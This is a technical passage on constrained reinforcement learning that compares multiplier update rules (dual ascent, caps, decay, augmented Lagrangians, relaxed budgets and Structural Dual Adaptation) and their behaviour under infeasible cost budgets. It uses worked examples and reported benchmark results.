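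None of these tests uses an infeasible budget, and the published rule for ρ would behave badly under one because it never lowers ρ and sets no upper limit on it. Suppose ρ starts at 0.1, the growth factor is 1.01 and the violation stays at 20. The threshold 1/ρ starts at 10 and only falls, so every update raises ρ by 1%. λ then grows exponentially, to about 340 after 100 updates and 29,000 after 500, whereas with a constant ρ it would be 200 and 1,000.

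Noise can have a similar effect even when the budget is feasible. Once 1/ρ is smaller than the typical error in the cost estimate, one unlucky batch is enough to raise ρ, and later batches can't lower it.

### A multiplier network with a quadratic penalty

Feasible Actor-Critic, which trains a network to output a separate multiplier for each state, tends to oscillate. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the network's shared weights, which can spread penalties to nearby safe states. When the policy changes and visits different states, the network can also lose penalties that are still needed elsewhere.

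Their method, ALaM, requires F(s) ≤ 0 at every possible starting state s, where F(s) measures whether the policy stays safe from s onwards. One choice for F(s) is the discounted number of future unsafe steps. ALaM adds a quadratic penalty for each state and computes a target for each multiplier:

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

It then trains the network on these targets with supervised learning. Feasible Actor-Critic instead moves the network's weights along the gradient of the Lagrangian, which can change the multipliers by the wrong amounts.

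A network with a single weight w shows the difference. Suppose it outputs w in one state and 3w in another, the violation is 1 in both states, and each multiplier should rise by 0.1. A gradient step of size 0.1, averaged over the two states, raises w by 0.2, so the multipliers rise by 0.2 and 0.6. Fitting the two targets by least squares raises w by only 0.04, so the multipliers rise by 0.04 and 0.12. A larger network could fit both targets more closely.

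Zhang and colleagues combine ALaM with the off-policy algorithm SAC and report better safety, higher return and more stable training than earlier methods. When they tried APPO's approach with a multiplier network, it reduced oscillation only slightly and often lowered the return. This suggests that the quadratic penalty isn't enough by itself and that how the network learns its multipliers also matters.

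They prove that the multipliers converge and that the policies approach the constrained optimum, but a constrained optimum exists only if some policy is safe for every possible starting state. When F(s) counts unsafe steps, it can't be negative, so the target for a state is never below its current multiplier. A safe policy has F(s) = 0, which leaves the multiplier unchanged, so it does not come down after an overshoot. If no policy is safe from a given state, F(s) stays above some positive minimum there, and the target keeps rising as long as training continues.

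## Capping the multiplier, letting it decay, or relaxing the budget

PID control and augmented Lagrangians change how λ moves, but λ still grows without limit if the budget is infeasible. A designer can stop the growth by capping λ, by shrinking it a little at every update, or by letting training raise the budget. All three methods penalize exceeding the budget, but they differ in how the penalty depends on the size of the violation.

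### A price for raising the budget

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, treat a stated limit as a nominal one that training may relax. Applied to a cost budget, the learner may raise d to d + u, but pays a price h(u) for doing so:

maximise J_r(π) − h(u) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d + u, with u ≥ 0

The price is zero at u = 0 and rises with u. Some increase makes any budget attainable, so this problem has a solution even when no policy can meet d. Its Lagrangian is:

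J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) + λu − h(u)

The new part, λu − h(u), does not depend on the policy, so the policy still trains on J_r − λJ_c. Only the multiplier update changes. For each λ, the learner picks the u that maximises λu − h(u) and adds this maximum to the dual function that dual ascent minimises.

Suppose every extra unit of budget costs λmax, so h(u) = λmax·u. The new part is then (λ − λmax)u. As long as λ is below λmax, the best u is zero and the dual function stays the same. Once λ is above λmax, a larger u is always better, so the dual function is infinite. Its minimum therefore lies between 0 and λmax, and the update becomes:

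λ ← min(λmax, max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)))

This is a multiplier cap.

Now suppose the price is quadratic, h(u) = u²/(2ξ). The new part peaks at u = ξλ, where it equals ξλ²/2. Adding this to the dual function changes its slope from −(J_c − d) to −(J_c − d) + ξλ, so the update becomes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d − ξλ))

Dual regularisation removes a fraction ηξ of λ at each update. λ stops changing when J_c − d = ξλ, so its equilibrium value is the violation divided by ξ. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) uses the same penalty, written (β/2)u², to relax a requirement that each layer of a neural network improve on the layer before it. The optimal relaxation is u = λ/β, so β corresponds to 1/ξ.

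| Price of exceeding the budget by u | Multiplier update | λ under an infeasible budget |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite for any u above zero | Ordinary dual ascent | Grows without limit |
| λmax·u | Dual ascent with a cap | λmax |
| u²/(2ξ) | Dual ascent with decay | Violation divided by ξ |

### Caps and decay on the three-policy robot

The three-policy robot chooses among A (return 10, cost 10), B (return 6, cost 4) and C (return 0, cost 2). It prefers B when λ is between 2/3 and 3, and C when λ is above 3. The table gives the average cost it settles at, with λ in brackets.

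| Budget | Dual ascent | Cap of 10 | Cap of 2 | Decay with ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (0.67) | 5 (0.67) | 5 (0.67) | 5.07 (0.67) |
| 3 | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 4 (2) | 3.3 (3) |
| 1 | 2 (no limit) | 2 (10) | 4 (2) | 2 (10) |

With the infeasible budget of 1, a cap of 10 does not change the robot's behaviour, because λ still passes 3 and the robot ends on C. A cap of 2 stops λ before it reaches 3, so the robot stays on B with a violation of 3. Switching to C would reduce the violation by 2, which at λ = 2 lowers the penalty by 4, but it would also lose 6 units of return.

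The budget of 3 is feasible, and meeting it requires λ = 3. Under a cap of 2, the robot always follows B, at a cost of 4, and permanently exceeds the budget. With decay, λ reaches 3 but stays there only if the robot keeps exceeding the budget by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The robot follows B 65% of the time and C otherwise, for a cost of 3.3 and a return of 3.9, compared with a return of 3 for the best compliant policy.

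A cap also removes some of the evidence about whether a budget is feasible. Under the cap of 2, the robot has the same λ, cost and return whether the budget is 3 or 1. A higher cap would lower the cost in both cases, but the robot would meet only the budget of 3. Someone would have to raise the cap to discover this difference.

The cap has to limit the penalty weight used to train the policy. Safeguarded augmented Lagrangians limit only the stored multiplier. A PID controller with a cap also needs an anti-windup rule for its running total.

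### When a penalty is exact

A cap λmax on the multiplier leaves the solution of a feasible problem unchanged if it is above the optimal multiplier λ*. The best attainable return is a concave function of the budget, and its slope at the actual budget d is at most λ*. Exceeding d by u therefore raises the return by at most λ*u but adds a penalty of λmax·u, which is larger when λmax exceeds λ*. If λmax equals λ*, a policy that violates the constraint can match the penalized return of the best policy that complies, and if λmax is smaller, some violating policy does better.

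The same condition applies without any multiplier update. A designer can train directly on

J_r − κ max(0, J_c − d)

with a fixed weight κ. Optimisation researchers call this an *exact penalty*, because a finite κ above λ* gives exactly the solution of the constrained problem. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O, 2022) builds this penalty into PPO. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes P3O's theory as proving exactness for a sufficiently large finite weight, though P3O trains on an approximation computed from samples.

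P3O does not always stay within budget in practice. The same paper reports P3O's results on HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks at three difficulty levels in which agents see only first-person camera images. P3O's mean cost met the budget in 10 of the 18 settings. At the hardest level of the Precipice Plunge task, its mean cost was 429 against a budget of 50. A weight below λ* would cause violations like this, but so could errors in the sampled approximation.

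An exact penalty applies only to cost above the budget, whereas the fixed-λ objective penalizes all cost. With a budget of 5 and λ fixed at 2, the three-policy robot chooses B, which has a return of 6 and a cost of 4. If λ can vary up to a cap of 2, it settles at 2/3, and the robot uses the whole budget for a return of 6.67. Hounie and colleagues find that a linear penalty on relaxing the budget matches a fixed penalty only if the solution's cost is at or above the limit. The two objectives are therefore the same once λ is stuck at its cap, with the cap acting as the fixed λ.

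They also point to a much older use of the linear penalty. A support vector machine separates two classes of data with a boundary and requires every example to lie on the correct side by some margin. If the classes overlap, no such boundary exists. The standard remedy, the *soft margin*, lets examples violate the requirement but adds a penalty proportional to the size of each violation.

If meeting the budget lowers the learner's return, a quadratic penalty on relaxing the budget always leaves some violation, as a quadratic penalty on its own does. The remaining violation is ξλ, and reducing ξ shrinks it. But if the budget is infeasible, dividing ξ by ten multiplies the value at which λ settles by ten once the robot has settled on its lowest-cost policy.

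A designer can combine the two prices. With h(u) = 4u + u²/(2ξ), the multiplier decays only by the part of it above 4:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d − ξ max(0, λ − 4)))

The three-policy robot now meets the budget of 3 exactly, because λ* is 3, which is below 4. With the budget of 1 and ξ = 0.1, λ stops rising at 4 + 1/0.1 = 14. The designer still has to guess a value above λ*, but a low guess does less harm than a low cap because λ can still rise past the guess.

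### What decay changes besides the limit

With decay, the multiplier settles at a finite value even in problems where no optimal multiplier exists. The robot that chooses a speed a, with reward a and cost 2 + a², can meet a budget of 2 only by standing still, and ordinary dual ascent raises its λ forever. With ξ = 0.1, λ stops at about 1.36, and the robot moves at a speed of 0.37 and exceeds the budget by 0.14. With ξ = 0.0001, λ stops at about 13.6, and the robot exceeds the budget by 0.0014.

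Decay also selects one multiplier when many are optimal. With a budget of 2, every λ of at least 3 is optimal for the three-policy robot, and noise in the cost estimate makes λ drift upwards. Decay brings λ back to 3, but the average cost then rises to 2.3.

Recovery from windup is faster too. In the earlier example, the robot needed 334 updates to leave C after the designer corrected the mistaken budget. With ξ = 0.1, λ would have levelled off near 10 and the robot would have left C after 39 updates, versus 47 with a cap of 10.

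Decay adds friction to the spring equation but also shifts its resting point. For Platt and Barr's method applied to minimising x²/2 subject to x = 1, with α = 4, a decay coefficient ξ raises the friction from 1 to 1 + 4ξ and moves the resting point from 1 to 1/(1 + ξ). Removing the overshoot completely requires ξ = 1.25, at which x settles at 0.44 instead of 1. Proportional control removed the overshoot without moving the resting point, so decay is a poor substitute for it.

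Even weak decay of λ is useful when nothing else damps the oscillations, as when the return and cost are linear in the visit frequencies. Theorists use it to prove that the latest policy converges, not just an average over training. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two earlier methods that add a quadratic term in λ to get this kind of convergence guarantee.

### Why convergence proofs cap λ or let it decay

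Proofs about dual methods have to bound products of λ and an error, such as the error in an estimated cost. These products can grow without limit if λ does. Capping λ prevents this, but the cap has to be above λ*, so the designer needs to know a positive lower bound on the slack before training.

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) studies tasks in which the rewards, constraints and transition probabilities change between episodes, such as driving in changing weather or matching an energy supply to changing demand. If every episode has a policy that satisfies the constraints with slack of at least s, and the designer knows s, the method caps λ at 2H/s and uses no decay. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. With H = 100, the cap is 400 for a slack of 0.5 and 20,000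 for a slack of 0.01.

The cap is twice the ceiling H/s on λ*, and the factor of two has a purpose. Suppose a proof shows that

lost return + C × violation ≤ δ

for some weight C. Exceeding the budget by V can gain at most λ*V in return, so the lost return is at least −λ*V and (C − λ*)V ≤ δ. If C is at least 2λ*, then V is at most 2δ/C. With C equal to λ*, the inequality would say nothing about V. This is the exact-penalty condition again, now with a margin.

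If slack may vanish in some episodes, any single cap may be too low for some optimal multipliers. In that case, Ding and Lavaei remove the cap and add decay. Without a cap, the term αH²λ² in their bound on lost return, where α is the policy's step size, can become arbitrarily large. Decay adds −(ξ − ηξ²)λ², which cancels this term if ξ is large enough. For example, with α = 0.00001, H = 100 and η = 0.1, ξ has to be about 0.101.

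Besides decay, their proof in this case requires the designer to know how much the constraints and transition probabilities can change within each block of episodes, so that a large λ does not amplify errors in the estimates. Some policy must still meet the constraint in every episode, so the result covers feasible problems with no slack but not infeasible ones. It also limits the sum of violations over all episodes, so compliance in some episodes can offset violations in others.

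*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) uses a cap and decay together. It requires a policy to meet its constraint under every transition model in a given set, since a robot's real surroundings may differ from the simulator. If some policy meets the constraint with slack ζ under the worst model, the optimal multiplier λ* is at most 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), and the method keeps λ below this value. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 0.1, the limit is 2,000. Adding models to the set can only reduce the slack, so a more cautious designer needs a higher cap and may end up with an infeasible problem.

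Their decay coefficient, ξ, shrinks towards zero during training. The decay makes the multiplier's objective curve upwards, which their convergence proof requires, and the bias it introduces fades as ξ falls. Under an infeasible budget, a shrinking ξ would let λ grow again, limited only by the cap. If the violation stays at 1 while ξ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the resting λ would rise from 10 to 1,000 without the cap.

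### Letting training choose the budget

A cap and a decay term keep u out of sight. Hounie and colleagues instead store the relaxation and update it alongside the multiplier. After several gradient steps on the network, their algorithm makes two changes, written here for a single cost budget:

u ← max(0, u − η_u(h′(u) − λ))

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(J_c − d − u))

The first line raises the budget while λ exceeds h′(u), the marginal penalty for relaxing it. The second raises λ while the cost exceeds the relaxed budget. Training settles at a *resilient equilibrium*, where h′(u) = λ. At that point, slightly increasing the budget would raise the return by as much as it raises the penalty h(u).

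Suppose the three-policy robot has a budget of 1, and relaxing it by u adds a quadratic penalty of 5u² (ξ = 0.1), whose derivative is 10u. C exceeds the budget by 1, so u rises to 1 and λ to 10, as with decay. The log now lists the relaxed budget of 2 next to the declared budget of 1, so anyone reading it can see how much the requirement changed during training.

Hounie and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if the best attainable loss is a convex function of the relaxation, and that it is unique if the penalty for relaxation is strictly convex. The link to multipliers also requires slack at some finite relaxation, though not at the nominal limit. This condition is easy to meet when the cost is bounded. If the cost cannot exceed 1,000, for example, a budget of 1,001 always leaves slack.

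The method relaxes even a feasible constraint if satisfying it would worsen the objective enough. With a quadratic penalty on relaxation, an easy constraint barely moves, a feasible but difficult one moves noticeably, and an infeasible one moves until some solution satisfies it. If a robot has two limits whose multipliers are 5 and 0.5 at equilibrium, training with ξ = 0.1 relaxes them by 0.5 and 0.05. Hounie and colleagues consider this desirable, and it probably is for their tests, which cover image classification and training one model across clients with different data. For a limit on collisions, a designer may prefer to hold the limit firm and let λ rise, even if the objective suffers.

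Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to constrained Markov decision processes. They argue that designers often cannot specify the right limits in advance. For example, an operator dividing a fixed resource among many users must choose each user's share, and the safety limits used in training may differ from those that suit a real robot. The nominal constraints may therefore be infeasible, so they extend two existing policy-gradient algorithms to find a policy and a relaxation of the constraints together, and they bound the error that remains after a finite number of updates.

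Their version can also tighten a constraint, because u may be negative. If the penalty on u also goes below zero, it rewards the learner for using less than its budget. If this penalty is linear with slope 2, the best u always equals J_c − d and the objective becomes J_r − 2(J_c − d). This is the fixed-λ objective with λ = 2, and the budget no longer affects which policy is best. With a curved penalty, the budget still matters because it determines the values of J_c at which the penalty's slope is low or high.

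In either version, the designer chooses h before training and a reviewer can read it. A penalty of 10 units of return for the first extra collision and 30 for the second is easier to question than a step size. But the convergence results guarantee compliance with the relaxed budget, which may be far from the declared one.

### Structural Dual Adaptation

A cap limits how large λ can get but not how abruptly it can change. For a frozen policy with mean cost c, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives the λ between 0 and λmax that minimises the Lagrangian. This λ is 0 if c is below the budget and λmax if c is above it. With a budget of 25 and a cap of 10, raising the cost from 24.9 to 25.1 moves λ from 0 to 10. Dual ascent smooths this jump by taking small steps, but λ then depends on past violations.

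Adding λ²/(2β) to the objective gives λ = β(c − d) above the budget, up to the cap. This is dual regularisation with β = 1/ξ, solved exactly at each update. The response is continuous, but it begins only once the policy has exceeded the budget. The paper's method, SDLA, is designed to respond earlier. It minimises

τ log E[ e^((R − λC)/τ) ] + λ(d − c) + λ²/(2β)

over λ between 0 and λmax, where R and C are the return and cost of a single episode. The minimum satisfies λ = β(c + m − d), unless this falls outside the interval. Here m is an average of episode costs that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return R − λC.

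If every episode costs the same, m equals c and λ = β(2c − d), so the penalty starts at half the budget. The paper's default is β = 0.1 and λmax = 10. With a budget of 25, the three responses are:

| Mean cost | Exact response with a cap of 10 | With the quadratic term only | SDLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 70 | 10 | 4.5 | 10 |

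The multiplier depends only on the current batch of episodes, so it has no windup, and an infeasible budget cannot push it above λmax. But the multiplier may be too low to bring the cost down. With a budget of 1 and β = 0.1, the three-policy robot settles on B at λ = 0.1 × (8 − 1) = 0.7, with a violation of 3. The robot would need a β above 1 to prefer C.

SDLA has no step size for λ because it finds the minimum directly by searching the interval. Each round cuts the interval by a third, so fifteen rounds locate λ to within about 0.02. The designer instead sets β, λmax and the temperature τ. The right τ depends on the units of reward. With τ = 1, an episode whose penalised return is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so m may reflect little more than the best-scoring episode in the batch.

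On HASARD, PPO with SDLA was the only method whose mean cost met the budget in all 18 settings, and it had the highest reward among the compliant methods in each. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, it earned 19.5, compared with 9.0 for PID control. Some margins were small, however. On the easiest level of Collateral Damage, PID control earned 43.3, compared with 44.0 for SDLA, and exceeded the budget of 5 by only 0.03. The comparison also used archived runs for the baselines, usually three per setting, but five new runs for SDLA.

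On speed-limited walking tasks with a budget of 25, SDLA reduced the share of training updates over budget from 38.7% under dual ascent to 6.7% for Ant, and from 41.7% to 13.0% for Walker2d. Its multiplier λ moved about ten times as far per update as dual ascent's. These fast changes did not prevent good compliance, presumably because they followed the current cost.

The paper also tests variants that replace d − c in the formula with a constant. Using d removes the early response, and using d/2 makes the penalty start at half the budget when all episodes cost the same. The results on Ant and on Swimmer are the reward, the mean cost and the share of updates over budget:

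| Variant | Ant | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| SDLA | 3200, 19.7, 6.7% | 116, 20.4, 27.1% |
| Constant d/2 | 3169, 25.5, 24.8% | 93, 23.7, 74.1% |
| Constant d | 3227, 51.4, 52.9% | 70, 28.8, 77.9% |
| Constant d, no quadratic term | 3136, 40.9, 27.8% | 96, 29.5, 87.7% |

Starting early accounts for most of the improvement on Ant, while using the current mean cost accounts for most of the drop in violations on Swimmer. The quadratic term matters less for compliance. SDLA's mean cost on Ant stayed below 25 at every β from 0.1 to infinity (where the term disappears), although λ moved about nine times as much without the term. Some of the reduction in violations comes from aiming below the budget, since SDLA averaged about 20 on both robots. Dual ascent with a budget of 20 would have been a useful comparison.

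According to the theory, a larger β tightens the limit on violation but loosens the limit on lost return. If some policy satisfies the constraint with slack s, and Δ is the largest possible gain in the objective over that policy, then the violation at equilibrium is at most Δ/(βs), provided the cap λmax is at least Δ/s. The lost return is at most β/4 times the square of the largest possible episode cost. If the cap is too low and λ reaches it, the violation can be as large as Δ/λmax − s.

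The convergence proof does not cover the settings used in the experiments. It assumes a finite problem, a policy stored as a table of action probabilities, and a small enough β. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, and the default τ and λmax, the paper's explicit constants require β to be smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so β = 0.1 may still be stable, though the only evidence for this is experimental.

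The experiments also do not test the cap under an infeasible budget. PPO with SDLA met every budget on both benchmarks, so all were attainable. On the walking tasks, λ came within 5% of the cap in 2.4% of updates on Swimmer and never on the other four robots.

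## Do these methods remove the tuning problem or move it?

A designer who struggles to find the right fixed penalty can let training adjust λ instead. But dual ascent needs a step size, and its variants add gains, a quadratic weight, a cap or a decay rate. A sceptic could argue that none of this makes the designer's job easier:

1. A fixed penalty works only if the designer chooses λ well.
2. Every method that adapts λ has settings of its own.
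3. Those settings are as hard to choose as λ.

The claim about fixed penalties holds for the fixed-λ objective, which penalises all cost. It is weaker for a penalty that starts only once the budget has run out. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) requires every episode to stay within budget, not just the average. It adds the remaining budget to the policy's input and replaces the reward with a fixed penalty n at every step after the budget runs out. On a double-pendulum task with a budget of 40, the average cost stayed between 37.7 and 38.4 and the average return between 72 and 84 as n varied from 10 to 100,000. Ramirez and colleagues likewise exclude penalties on the violation alone from their criticism of fixed penalties.

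### What each method asks the designer to set

The claim that every adaptive method has its own settings is plainly true. Besides the cost budget d, which all the adaptive methods share, the main ones are:

| Method | Settings | Units | Limit on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-λ objective | λ | Return per unit of cost | λ never changes |
| Dual ascent | η | Return per unit of cost squared | None |
| PID control | K_P, K_I, K_D | Return per unit of cost squared | None |
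| Augmented Lagrangian | ρ, sometimes a separate η | Return per unit of cost squared | None |
| Multiplier cap | λmax | Return per unit of cost | λmax |
| Dual regularisation | ξ | Cost squared per unit of return | Violation divided by ξ |
| Relaxed budget | Penalty h(u) for raising the budget by u | Return | Slope of h where training settles |
| Structural Dual Adaptation | β | Return per unit of cost squared | λmax |
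| | τ | Return | |
| | λmax | Return per unit of cost | |

The last three methods before Structural Dual Adaptation also need a step size, and most PID controllers need smoothing weights and a delay for the derivative term.

The units of the step size η support the sceptic's argument, because they are harder to interpret than those of a fixed λ. Dual ascent multiplies η by a violation to get a change in λ, so η is measured in return per unit of cost squared. If a designer starts counting cost in hundreds, the right fixed λ rises by a factor of 100, but the equivalent step size rises by a factor of 10,000. Nobody has an intuition for such a quantity, but the designer doesn't need one if a wide range of step sizes works. The sceptic's argument therefore depends on the claim that the step size is difficult to tune.

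### One step size on eight tasks

The largest body of evidence comes from Spoor and colleagues. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of the tasks a robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four it runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. From the results, they picked the best fixed multiplier for each of two budgets and compared it with dual ascent and PID control. They repeated every configuration ten times, which took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours in total.

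Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently best. They rank methods by return, counting only those whose average cost meets the budget. By that rule, dual ascent comes first in seven of the 16 combinations of task and budget, PID control in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining combination, no method meets the budget. Many of the leads are smaller than the variation between runs.

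The two methods took very different amounts of tuning, which weakens the apparent support for the sceptic. Choosing the fixed multipliers took 250 runs per task, and their average cost still exceeded the budget in seven of the 16 cases. Dual ascent used a step size of 0.035 and a starting λ of 1 throughout, and it exceeded the budget in four cases, by at most 2.8. One untuned step size therefore controlled cost better than multipliers chosen separately for each task, which is good evidence that the step size η is easier to choose than λ.

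Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, as Stooke and colleagues suggested, so differences in reward scale between tasks no longer mattered. Without this rescaling, the same step size η would probably have suited fewer tasks.

Fixed multipliers have a further weakness, which better tuning cannot remove. Two runs with the same λ can end at very different costs, because each run finds a different policy. On the running tasks with a budget of 400, the average cost and its standard deviation across ten runs were:

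| Robot | Fixed multiplier | Dual ascent | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 429 ± 199 | 358 ± 35 | 347 ± 45 |
| Walker2d | 410 ± 319 | 382 ± 59 | 418 ± 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 284 ± 428 | 315 ± 191 | 387 ± 62 |
| Ant | 506 ± 296 | 323 ± 163 | 377 ± 132 |

An adaptive multiplier responds to the cost of its own run, which makes costs vary less between runs. Costs still vary widely for HalfCheetah and Ant, so individual runs can be well over budget even when the average is within it. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter budget than they need.

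### PID control with very small gains

PID control exceeded the budget in seven of the 16 cases. Its worst result relative to the budget was on PointGoal1. The table gives return and then cost:

| Budget | Fixed multiplier | Dual ascent | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.80, 8.49 | 6.62, 9.06 | 22.34, 27.47 |
| 25 | 23.80, 25.48 | 22.83, 25.52 | 24.73, 30.84 |

With a budget of 10, PID control achieved more than three times the return of dual ascent, but only because it largely failed to enforce the constraint.

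The gains probably explain this. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, whereas Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 or 1 in their main comparison. At a violation of 17.5, a K_P of 0.0001 adds less than 0.002 to λ. The controller was therefore almost the same as dual ascent with a step size 350 times smaller than 0.035.

Each run lasted 35 million steps, collected in 1,750 batches of 20,000. If λ changes once per batch, a constant violation of 17.5 raises it by only about 3 over the whole run. λ was probably still climbing when training stopped. The same gains did better on the running tasks, where violations can reach the hundreds and move λ much faster.

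Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains, which they describe as the most common in practice. Proportional control was effectively switched off in their tests, so we can learn little about it from their results. The results do show that gains can be badly wrong, and that copying common values between tasks is unsafe when the costs differ in scale.

Someone reading the log could have spotted the problem, since a cost far above the budget and a slowly rising λ are both signs that K_I is too small. The designer would then have to raise K_I, perhaps by a factor of 100. The exact factor would matter little if as wide a range of K_I values works here as it did for Stooke and colleagues.

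### When extra gains bring no benefit

Sootla and colleagues used larger gains, with K_P at 0.1 and K_I at 0.01. They compared PID control with dual ascent, both added to TRPO, on a robot arm that reaches for a target and on two navigation tasks. They found no significant difference in performance "even after significant tuning efforts", though they credit PID control with somewhat steadier training. On two of the tasks, the episode costs recorded during training were:

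| Task and budget | Method | Mean cost | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 10 | Dual ascent | 6.44 | 14.85 |
| | PID control | 5.68 | 10.94 |
| Point Goal, 20 | Dual ascent | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| | PID control | 18.24 | 59.78 |

Dual ascent already kept the mean cost within budget on both tasks, so PID control had little to correct. The robot arm is also an imperfect test because none of the multiplier methods converged on it. The comparison doesn't contradict Stooke and colleagues, who measured the total violation over training on tasks where dual ascent visibly oscillated. But it suggests that PID's extra controller gains are not always worth adding. Ramirez and colleagues similarly advise starting with plain dual ascent for deep learning in general, and adding damping only if it oscillates or fails to converge.

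Sootla and colleagues also searched for better dual ascent settings. On the double pendulum, they tried step sizes of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05 while varying three other training settings, and nothing clearly beat the defaults, which included a step size of 0.05. On the robot arm, they settled on 0.03 but changed other settings too, so it is unclear how much the step size contributed.

### How wide a range works

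Ramirez and colleagues tested a much wider range on a small problem outside reinforcement learning. A linear model has to sort 400 points into two classes, and its average predicted probability for one class must be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed penalty coefficients and then as step sizes for dual ascent. Some of the results, as average probability and then accuracy:

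| Value | As a fixed coefficient | As a step size | Final λ with that step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.0%, 99.75% | 50.3%, 99.75% | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 50.0%, 99.75% | 59.6%, 96.25% | 1.63 |
| 0.01 | 50.0%, 99.75% | 70.0%, 84.25% | 1.83 |
| 1 | 54.2%, 99.5% | 70.0%, 84.25% | 1.83 |
| 2.15 | 75.0%, 74.0% | 70.0%, 84.25% | 1.83 |
| 100 | 99.5%, 50.0% | 70.0%, 84.25% | 1.83 |

Every step size from 0.00215 to 100, a roughly 46,000-fold range, reached the target, while none of the fixed coefficients did. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a coefficient that works, and the final λ of 1.83 suggests it would be near that value. But the designer would have to find that narrow region for each new problem, whereas λ reaches it automatically with almost any reasonable step size.

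Reinforcement learning is probably more sensitive to the step size than the linear model was. The linear model used all its data at every update, so it computed the constraint exactly. A policy's cost is usually estimated by averaging over a few episodes. With a step size of 100, an error of 1 in that average would move λ by 100.

The evidence from noisier problems is mixed. Stooke and colleagues found that proportional control helped across several orders of magnitude of K_I, and a single setting of νPI met different requirements in every layer of an image network. But the disturbance-rejection controller was sensitive to its gains. Ramirez and colleagues themselves call robustness the central unsolved problem on the optimisation side. They say settings such as damping coefficients and, to a lesser extent, step sizes may need retuning for each new problem.

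### What a stated budget adds

Ramirez and colleagues mainly argue that a poor step size and a poor penalty coefficient cause different kinds of error. With a poor step size, training may converge slowly or oscillate, but the budget still defines success. With a poor coefficient, training may perfectly solve a problem the designer didn't intend, and the objective contains no record of what the designer wanted. This argument doesn't depend on how many settings a method has or how wide a range each one tolerates.

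A designer who tunes a fixed λ already needs an acceptable level of cost in mind to recognise a good λ, so the budget is not an additional choice. The adaptive methods require the designer to state this level explicitly. It can then carry over to another network or training algorithm, whereas the matching λ may not.

The argument is strongest when an external limit sets the budget, such as a law or the heat a motor can tolerate. It is weaker when the units of cost have little meaning. For example, Dai and colleagues' budget of −3 for their language model was only a score from a learned cost model.

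A budget can also have effects that are hard to predict from its units, such as the jump in return on PointGoal1 between budgets of 10 and 25. Spoor and colleagues observe that people often set budgets arbitrarily, and recommend testing each task at two or three budgets where the trade-off differs, such as 15 and 40 on PointGoal1. They found these values by plotting return against cost for their 25 fixed multipliers. If no outside requirement determines the budget, choosing it well may take the same kind of search that the adaptive method was supposed to avoid.

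### A cap chosen by sweeping fixed multipliers

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* is a clear case of moving the tuning problem. Its multiplier acts after training, when the network's weights are fixed. At each step, the method multiplies the probability of every action by e^(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. λ starts at zero on each new task, and dual ascent updates it after every episode, up to a cap λmax.

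The cap comes from the paper's sweep of eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, and its rule of keeping 75% of the unpenalised return. The caps range from 1 on the DarkRoom grid world to 30 on PointGoal and Ant. A designer who wanted a fixed multiplier would run the same sweep.

The paper does pick a fixed multiplier from this sweep, for comparison. Among the values up to the cap whose return is not clearly below that at λ = 0, it takes the one with the fewest episodes over budget. On CarGoal, even 0.3 fails this stricter test, though multipliers up to 10 pass the 75% rule, and the paper uses 0.3 as the closest value. The results on new tasks, as final return and then the share of episodes over budget, were:

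| Environment | Cap | Fixed λ | With fixed λ | With adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 | 0.831, 19.0% | 0.832, 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 | 0.150, 13.7% | 0.164, 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 | 0.484, 18.7% | 0.461, 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 | 220.8, 18.0% | 218.5, 15.8% |
| Ant | 30 | 10 | 274.4, 17.4% | 286.4, 18.4% |

The adaptive multiplier reduces violations in three environments, by at most 2.3 percentage points, and increases them in Ant. The gain is modest, especially since each trial has its own randomly chosen budget, which should favour a multiplier that can adjust to it.

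The cap also determines how fast λ moves, because the step size is set equal to the cap. If an episode exceeds its budget by a tenth of the largest budget in the environment's range, λ rises by a tenth of the cap. This speed matters because each task has only 10 to 50 episodes. The ratio of step size to cap was tuned once, on DarkRoom, and reused in the other four environments, but the cap needed a sweep in every environment.

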